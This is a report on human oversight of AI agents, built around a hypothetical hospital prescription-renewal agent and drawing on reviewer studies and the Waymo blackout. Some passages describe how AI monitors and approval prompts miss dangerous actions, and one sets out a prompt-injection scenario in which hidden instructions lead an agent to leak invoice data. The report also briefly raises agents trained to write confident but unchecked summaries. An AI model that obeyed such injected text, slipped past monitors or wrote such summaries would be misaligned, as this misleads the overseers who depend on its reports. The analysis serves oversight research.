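The oversight principle also says that agents should earn greater autonomy by proving reliable. An update complicates this because the old version earned the good record. Elsewhere, the companion report asks model developers to signal important changes and deployers to renew an agent's authorisation when its underlying model changes. The hospital group might follow that advice by giving the new version only 200 renewals a day at first and having pharmacists read them all. About four of the 200 would contain the date error, so a pharmacist would have a good chance of spotting it on the first day.

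### Tracking and tracing

Can people in several different organisations control an agent at all? In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind.

Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, changed. Their example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its original pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

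The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be close to the action. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) interprets the account as designed for systems that involve many people, in which only some of them need to meet both conditions. A distributed team can therefore qualify in principle.

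After the Friday update, the prescription agent fails the tracking condition because it responds to the filing date, much as the classifier responded to snow. The failure is hard to see because the agent still follows the doctor's original prescription exactly. Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to an action, such as the instruction to renew this drug, from more distant plans, values and professional commitments, such as protecting patients with weak kidneys. An agent can follow the instruction and still neglect the commitment behind it. The hospital group could test for this by copying a patient's record, changing only the date of the blood sample and checking whether the agent now escalates the case, though this method works only for reasons that somebody thinks to test.

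Tracing can fail even when the team has all the necessary knowledge. Suppose an engineer at the agent builder had read that the new version handles dates differently, but assumed that pharmacists would catch any errors. The medical director accepts responsibility for the service but has never heard of the update. Neither person meets both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in the military, where programmers may know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it while overestimating the weapon. The engineer needs to tell the director what has changed and what could go wrong before the service switches to the new version.

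The two conditions are easier to apply to a particular failure than to a whole system. They leave open whose reasons should count and how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. A system can also meet both conditions while serving bad aims. A hospital group that deliberately made its agent choose cheap drugs over suitable ones could be in full control of it.

### Naming a responsible person

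If at least one person has to understand the agent and accept responsibility for it, organisations may name someone who has little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the *moral crumple zone* describes this risk. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The weekend pharmacist could easily be blamed because the log shows their name and a suspiciously short queue, even though they never saw the 80 missing cases and were not told about the update. Passi and Singh warn that organisations may put a nearby person "in charge" while vendors, product settings and managers' priorities shape what the agent does.

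Spreading responsibility across the whole chain creates a different problem, because nobody has to explain what happened when a patient is harmed. The developer announced its new version, the builder sent a notice, the hospital group relied on the builder and the pharmacist dealt with every case that arrived, so all four can defend what they did. The hiring example in Gaube and colleagues' trials showed a similar risk within a single organisation.

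Baum and colleagues separate *answerability*, the duty to explain and justify what happened, from blameworthiness, which makes a person a fitting target of resentment. In their account, whoever sets an agent's agenda is answerable for the harm the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They must account for whether the agenda protected what their role required them to protect, and whether they inspected and revised it often enough for the risks, even if they did not foresee the particular renewal. The provider still has its own duty to supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has its own duty to appoint a competent overseer.

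This makes a good case for naming the medical director. The director could have insisted on advance notice of updates and should have to explain why the contract allowed a switch on a Friday evening. The builder should have to explain why it made one. But the director also needs the power to refuse an update and pay for weekend staff. Otherwise, the hospital group has only shifted the blame to a more senior person who has too little control. The distinction between answerability and blame may be lost in a newspaper report or a disciplinary hearing, where someone who has to explain a patient's death is likely to be blamed for it. Choosing a person for their power over the agent at least makes it more likely that the blame falls on someone who could have prevented the harm.

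### Commitment 8: four responsibilities at the model developer

The same questions arise for the model's developer, where the update began. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet certain duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Commitment 8 deals with responsibility for *systemic risk*, which in the code means dangers specific to the capabilities of these models. This use of "systemic" is unrelated to the systemic layer of oversight in a hospital.

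Companies that sign the code agree to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight:** a board committee or another suitable independent body supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** executives in charge of work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, manage that risk and the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with risk management and checks it. This person must not also run research or product development.
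- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board or an equivalent body whether the arrangements are adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

A company that follows this allocation, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to comply, and smaller firms have simpler options. The executives who own a risk can change the product but also have reasons to release it on time, so somebody outside research and product development has to monitor them.

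The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" that banks and airlines use. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposed this structure for AI companies. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that researchers, the first line, report to the chief executive, while risk managers and internal auditors, the second and third lines, report to the board or its committees. A risk manager can then raise a concern without going through the person whose product caused it.

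Commitment 8 also requires companies to give the people who hold these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, because titles alone achieve little. It asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture as well, and one sign of this might be staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on the four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

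At the company that makes the prescription agent's model, the head of product might be responsible for the decision to retire the old version. The chief risk officer could ask whether customers had enough time to test the replacement. But Commitment 8 does not require that question, and a misread date in one hospital group's records is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The commitment also assigns no roles at the agent builder or the hospital.

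If a model's involvement leads to serious harm to someone's health, the code normally requires the developer to send the authorities an initial report within 15 days of learning of that involvement, or within 10 days if someone has died. But a developer that never sees prescriptions has to learn about the harm from the hospital or the agent builder, so the code asks developers to tell customers and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

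## Which actions should wait for a person, and how many can people review?

An *approval gate* is a point at which an agent must wait for a person's decision. Gating every action would overwhelm the reviewers, but without any gates, people would discover damage only after it happened. A deployer therefore has to choose which actions to gate, then check that it has enough people to review them.

### Sorting actions by risk

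Whether an action should wait for a person depends mostly on how much harm it could do, whether anyone can undo it, how uncertain the decision is, and how soon it has to happen. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, gives banks a similar list: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Under this approach, a large transfer to a new recipient may need a person's judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not.

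Amazon's cloud division sorts actions into three tiers in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. An agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone. It goes ahead with medium-risk actions but lets an operator know, and it waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. The prescription agent's work might divide like this:

| Action | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | Tier |
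|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a renewal | Very little while it is a draft | Yes | Autonomous |
| Send a renewal for a stable patient with recent tests | Usually moderate | Until the patient takes the medicine | Notify |
| Send a renewal when the last kidney test is more than six months old | Serious | Until the patient takes the medicine | Approve |

Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how the system is designed. If the hospital group holds each routine renewal for an hour before sending it, staff can cancel it without phoning a pharmacy. Anthropic also relies on reversibility in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the agent can freely read files and edit those in the current project, because programmers can review the edits and restore an earlier version. Most other actions, including web requests and changes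 elsewhere on the computer, first go to an AI monitor, a model that checks each action and can block it.

Uncertainty is harder to use because an agent can be wrong without registering any doubt, as the prescription agent was after the Friday update. The medical director's emergency rule about drugs that the kidneys clear would have kept those cases in the queue, because the rule doesn't depend on how the agent reads a date.

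An approval gate can work only when there is enough time for a person to review the action. A repeat prescription can usually wait until the afternoon, but emergency braking must happen immediately.

### A rule for when review is worthwhile

A simple rule compares the harm that a review can be expected to prevent with what the review costs. Review an action when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error in time, and *c* is the cost of the review.

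Suppose 1% of prescription renewals are wrong, a pharmacist catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs €5. If an error would lead to a hospital stay costing €10,000, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × €10,000 = €70, far more than it costs. If an error would waste €500 of medicine, a review prevents an expected loss of only €3.50, less than it costs. On average, reviews save money when an error would cost more than about €714.

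Good sorting changes *p*, and therefore whether review is worthwhile. In the earlier example, the triggers send the pharmacist 100 renewals a day, of which 12 are harmful, so *p* is 12% and review is worthwhile for any loss above about €60. Of the other 1,900 renewals, 8 are harmful, so *p* is about 0.4% and the break-even loss rises to roughly €1,700.

The rule leaves out several things, including that reviewers sometimes block sound renewals and that the delay can harm patients. If a pharmacist wrongly stops 2% of sound renewals, and each mistake costs €100, a review costs about €7 rather than €5.

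Rights are also hard to include in the calculation. If an agent wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the financial loss may be small, but the person may be entitled to have a human consider the case regardless of the average saving. Pan adds that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely change anything, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

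For rare catastrophes, the rule's answer can vary enormously because it depends on the probability of error, *p*, which nobody knows. If an error could cause a loss of €1 billion, a review prevents an expected loss of €700 when *p* is one in a million, but only 70 cents when *p* is one in a billion. An ordinary operating record is far too short to tell those two probabilities apart. Deployers would do better to require human approval for such actions, or forbid them, than to wait for an estimate of *p*.

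### How many reviewers it takes

If a pharmacist needs 3 minutes to check a renewal, 2,000 renewals take 100 hours. A pharmacist who can concentrate on this work for 5 hours a day can check 100, so the hospital group needs 20 pharmacists every day. If each works five days out of seven, the group needs 28 in total, plus cover for illness and holidays.

Few deployers would pay for that. Pan cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while use of the AI model made up 20 to 25%. Costs will differ elsewhere, but the example shows that review can become the main expense of running an agent.

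The 100 escalated renewals need only one pharmacist. At a 70% catch rate, that pharmacist stops about 8 of the 12 harmful ones and spends 36 minutes for each error caught. Checking the remaining 1,900 would take another 95 hours and catch between 5 and 6 of the 8 errors there, or about 17 hours per error caught. Some hospitals might still check them all if those errors could kill, but improving the triggers would probably help more.

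### Queues and fan-out

Having enough hours in the day does not guarantee quick answers, because cases arrive unevenly. Queueing theory gives the mean turnaround for a single reviewer, from the arrival of a case to the decision:

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Here *μ* is the number of cases the reviewer can handle in an hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. A pharmacist who spends 3 minutes on each case can handle 20 an hour. If 16 arrive each hour, the mean turnaround is 15 minutes, including the 3 minutes of review. If 19 arrive, it is an hour, four times as long. If 20 or more arrive, the queue tends to keep growing.

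The formula applies when cases arrive at random and independently, review times vary randomly around their average, and the reviewer takes cases in order without a break. Real queues are messier, but delays still climb steeply as a reviewer nears full capacity. This affects staffing because 100 escalated cases take a pharmacist 5 hours to review, and if they also arrive over 5 hours, the pharmacist has no slack and falls behind. If they arrive over an 8-hour shift, the mean turnaround is 8 minutes, but the hospital pays for 3 hours in which the pharmacist is available and not reviewing.

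A backlog can last much longer than the surge that caused it. If 40 cases arrive in one hour and the pharmacist can review only 20, the other 20 are left over. Once arrivals return to 16 an hour, the pharmacist reduces the backlog by only 4 cases an hour and needs 5 hours to clear it.

Robotics researchers approach the problem from the other side and ask how many machines one person can look after. They call this number *fan-out*:

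fan-out = (unattended time / attention time) + 1

If an agent can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can look after 27/3 + 1 = 10 agents. While the person attends to one agent, the other nine work by themselves. This works only if the agents need help one after another without overlapping, the person can switch between them instantly, and the agents all need about the same amount of help. Switching is rarely instant, and if the person needs 2 minutes to work out what an agent has been doing, each agent takes 5 minutes of attention and the person can look after only 6. Even with no switching time, ten agents would keep the person busy every minute, so two simultaneous requests would start a queue.

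When requests arrive at the same time, someone or something has to choose between them. *IIFL* (2023), a paper on robot fleets, models people supervising a larger number of robots. Each person can help only one robot at a time, and people may respond differently to the same problem. It aims to assign people so that the fleet performs as well as possible for the human effort it uses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likewise treats overseeing hundreds of agents as a matter of deciding which ones deserve scrutiny. It recommends giving supervisors summaries of each agent's activity over time, which could also reduce the time they lose when switching between agents.

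### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. When a car asks for help, a remote assistant gives advice, which the car can reject. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 cars per person, though not every car is on the road at once and some assistants handle only certain kinds of request. Waymo treats its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, published by his office with a reply from the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies.

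A fan-out of 43 is possible if cars seldom need help. If each request took 30 seconds of an assistant's time and requests were evenly spaced, each car could ask for help about once every 21 minutes. That might be enough on a normal day, but not if the traffic lights failed across a large part of a city.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's public utilities regulator, some lights failed from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at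 about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. In its account of a city hearing, SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

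The cars could mostly handle the junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The queueing formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but here one power cut prompted many cars to request help at once, so a staffing level that had worked on thousands of ordinary days offered little protection.

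Stopping is a sensible default when one robotaxi can't determine how to proceed, but it works badly when many stop on the same streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Human assistants might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Waymo said it had set the confirmation rule out of caution in its early days and was adjusting it to the size of its fleet. Fewer requests shorten the queue but leave more decisions to the cars, so the change improves safety only if the cars handle dark junctions well without help.

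### When nobody answers in time

A *time-out* limits how long an action can wait for a person. For example, the hospital group passes a case to a second pharmacist if the first doesn't answer within an hour. AWS recommends either escalating in this way or using a safe default, and advises deployers to monitor the length of the review queue.

What counts as safe depends on the work. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, the truck is meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent normally looks for another approach when the AI monitor blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it hands over to a person. If it is running where it cannot ask anyone, the run ends instead. Unfinished software can usually wait until the next day.

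The power cut is a reason to test a default on many cases at once. Suppose the hospital group's default is to hold every renewal that a pharmacist has not answered. If the laboratory's computers fail and the agent cannot get recent results, it may escalate a thousand renewals in a morning, and holding them all would leave many patients without medicine. For low-risk drugs, a better default might be to supply a week's medicine at the existing dose, which would give the pharmacists time to catch up.

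A deployer can also reduce the number of requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company that replied to Senator Markey, monitors how busy its remote staff are. It can make fewer taxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. The hospital group could similarly slow the prescription agent whenever more than 20 cases are waiting.

### What people do with approval prompts

Coding agents provide some of the best data on how people respond to approval requests, because programmers may see dozens or hundreds of them a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests turned off.

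A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. A perfect pharmacist would approve 99% of the prescription agent's renewals, because 99% of them are fine. Within OpenAI, an automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that the company's coding agent, Codex, escalated. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to plant errors and count how many they catch.

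Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to care, and Anthropic was making the case for switching most users to automatic review. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts wear people out but notes that the monitor would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

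The decline during a session matters for the review rule. With *p* = 0.01 and *L* = €10,000, a review prevents €70 of expected loss when *d* = 0.7, but only €5, exactly what it costs, when *d* = 0.05. Pharmacists may be much more careful than paid software testers, but if their attention fades in a similar way, requiring them to review trivial actions makes their reviews of serious ones less effective. Removing prompts could then improve the remaining reviews.

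Experienced users seem to choose step-by-step approval less often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Among users in general, the most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32% of cases).

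Anthropic interprets this as people changing strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate fits that explanation, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed. Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt. Anthropic uses the study to argue against rules that require approval for every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test with planted commands supports the conclusion for routine prompts.

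### Reviewing in batches

People can also review related actions together, as a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives the reviewer more to judge, including whether the agent has understood the task. However, many rejections may have more to do with preference than safety.

The prescription agent could hold 40 renewals of the same drug and show them in one table, sorted by kidney function. An unusually high dose would stand out, and the pharmacist might finish in 20 minutes instead of the two hours that 40 separate reviews would take. But with a single "approve all" button, one careless click could approve every error in the table. The hospital could reduce that risk by disabling the button until the pharmacist has opened the most unusual cases.

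Approving a whole type of action in advance is riskier than approving each action, because the reviewer never sees the later cases. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. The risk depends largely on how broadly the user defines the type. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had written standing permissions for any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice allows the agent to run almost anything.

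### Widening autonomy on a good record

The Singapore Consensus's companion report proposes that agents earn their autonomy. To apply this, a deployer can start with many approval gates and remove them gradually. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not increase automatically with an agent's abilities. Even a very capable prescription agent could therefore have to wait for approval.

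A record of reviewed cases must be long to show that errors are rare. If reviewers find no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 200 renewals in the earlier trial of a new model version, that limit is 1.5%. Even a perfect result would not show that the new version was as good as the old one, which made errors in 1% of cases. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital group would need 30,000 renewals without an error. The agent handles that many in 15 days, but checking them all would take 20 pharmacists. Any errors the pharmacists miss would count as successes and make the agent look more reliable than it is.

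The main objection is that reliability on familiar work may not carry over to new tasks. An agent with a spotless record on blood pressure tablets has not shown that it can choose a dose for a child. The same applies when only the surroundings change. Waymo's confirmation rule worked during smaller power cuts before it caused a backlog in December. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that the company's cars have kept meeting situations for which they have no scripted response as it has expanded to 15 US cities.

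The hospital group could therefore grant autonomy separately for each drug, patient group and clinic, and require approval again after an update or a change in the data. It could also keep sending pharmacists a random sample of the renewals that no longer need approval. Reviewing 50 a day would take two and a half hours. At an error rate of 1%, the sample would contain a harmful renewal about every other day, so the group might notice if the rate began to rise.

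## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. A fair test would also measure how often they refused safe commands, because someone who refused every command would score 100% and get no work done. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to score people both on the errors they catch and on the sound cases they stop by mistake.

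### Hits, misses and false alarms

An overseer who stops a harmful action scores a *hit*, and one who lets it through has a *miss*. Stopping a sound action is a *false alarm*. Suppose the hospital group paid for enough pharmacists to check all 2,000 renewals, and they stopped 70% of the harmful ones and 5% of the sound ones. A day's results would look like this:

| | Pharmacist stops it | Pharmacist lets it through |
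|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful renewals | 14 hits | 6 misses |
| 1,980 sound renewals | 99 false alarms | 1,881 go ahead correctly |

Only 14 of the 113 stopped renewals, about one in eight, are harmful. Sound renewals are so common that even a 5% false-alarm rate stops 99 of them, which takes up the pharmacists' time and delays patients' treatment.

A measure called *d*′ ("d-prime") combines the two rates to show how well a person can tell harmful cases from sound ones:

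*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. *z*(70%) is about 0.52 and *z*(5%) is about −1.65, so the pharmacists' *d*′ is about 2.17. A *d*′ of 0 would mean they stopped harmful and sound renewals equally often, which is no better than guessing.

The formula assumes that harmful renewals look more suspicious to a pharmacist on average, though some look ordinary and some sound ones look odd. It also assumes that the pharmacist stops every renewal above a certain level of suspicion, and that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and sound renewals. *d*′ measures how far apart the two groups are, and it doesn't depend on where the pharmacist sets the level. With a *d*′ of 2.17, a pharmacist who stops 20% of sound renewals catches about 18 of the 20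 harmful ones but raises 396 false alarms. A pharmacist who stops only 1% of sound renewals raises 20 false alarms and catches about 9 harmful renewals.

Telling pharmacists to be more careful may therefore only make them more nervous. To raise *d*′, they need better information, more skill or more time.

### Experiments with agents

An agent's action can be harmful because of something that happened several steps earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows the problem.

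Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers need to see in such cases. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays, and the refusal rates give the following values of *d*′:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | *d*′ | Median time |
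|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, reorganised around the action's combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

More information helped people distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, but also made them more inclined to refuse. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain. After adjustment, the reorganised display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

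At these rates, most of the renewals stopped in the hospital would be sound, because only 1% of renewals there are harmful. A pharmacist who matched the best display's results would catch 15 of the 20 harmful renewals and stop about 280 sound ones. A pharmacist who rarely sees an error would probably stop fewer renewals, both harmful and sound. The experiment also used correct summaries, but the software meant to produce them missed about 11% of violations in a separate test.

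Uninformative prompts also cause problems outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

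Reviewers have similar difficulty when they check an agent's finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

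In the second study, people who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps caught 39% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for those who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing a mistake in one of its steps.

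The third study compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they caught one, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. However, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The groups are small, but a display that makes mistaken reviewers more confident could discourage them from asking for a second opinion.

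Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

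Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the misses came from doing nothing. In 23 cases, they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more by other routes.

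In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, asking the prescription agent whether a dose is right is a generic check, while comparing the date of the blood sample with the date in the agent's log could have exposed the fault in the Friday update.

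Seeing a failure may make people more attentive, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs a larger test.

Professional developers also rely on shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls beforehand, plan with the agent, monitor it as it runs and review its work afterwards. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers in this research trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed the tests.

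Supervision can also have drawbacks when it works. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents use websites with manipulative designs and could approve or veto the agents' actions. Hossain and colleagues note that this kind of supervision helps people avoid the manipulation but narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

An agent may not recover from an error even when someone catches it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examines how clinical AI systems continue after a correction. Structured corrections resolved between 67% and 79% of first errors, depending on the source of the cases. Bare rejections resolved only 16% to 32%, while 24% of errors disappeared with no intervention. But new potential harm followed 28% to 33% of the structured corrections, compared with 16% to 25% of the bare rejections. These figures measure how the AI responds to corrections,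 not how often clinicians notice errors. They suggest that a pharmacist who corrects the prescription agent should also check what it does next.

### Experiments with AI advice

In most trials with clinicians, the AI gives advice. The clinician has the patient's information and makes the decision, so a wrong suggestion should be easier to reject than an error somewhere in an agent's work. Even so, wrong advice strongly influences clinicians.

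*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

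The problem also occurs in tasks that don't involve images. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Training does not necessarily protect people either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six fictitious cases, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT gave deliberately wrong recommendations scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not include untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

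A warning at the moment of decision may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendation was wrong in three. To set their expectations, doctors in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a traffic-light signal based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit depends on the other models detecting ChatGPT's errors.

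The advice trials are useful evidence that plausible output can mislead experts in their own field. They are weaker evidence of how often a pharmacist would catch an agent's errors. Between 30% and 50% of the suggestions in the test cases were wrong, and the doctor had to make a decision at a clear point in each case. An agent may make one harmful error in 100 renewals and never ask for a decision.

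### Losing the skill to check

Skill affects how many errors people catch. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. If working with AI gradually weakens people's skill in the underlying task, they will also become worse overseers.

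A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. AI can help doctors by pointing out suspected adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or 60 fewer patients per 1,000 (95% interval 16 to 105).

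The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool was introduced. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The AI in the study assisted doctors, whereas an agent that does the whole task gives them even less practice.

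Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight of agents "degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to judgement, which people keep sharp by looking for evidence, comparing explanations and working through problems. They also warn that newcomers who leave this work to an agent may never learn to do it.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. Tired overseers tend to approve confident, fluent summaries without checking them, so training on those approvals could produce agents that write more such summaries. There is less evidence for this loop than for the loss of skill.

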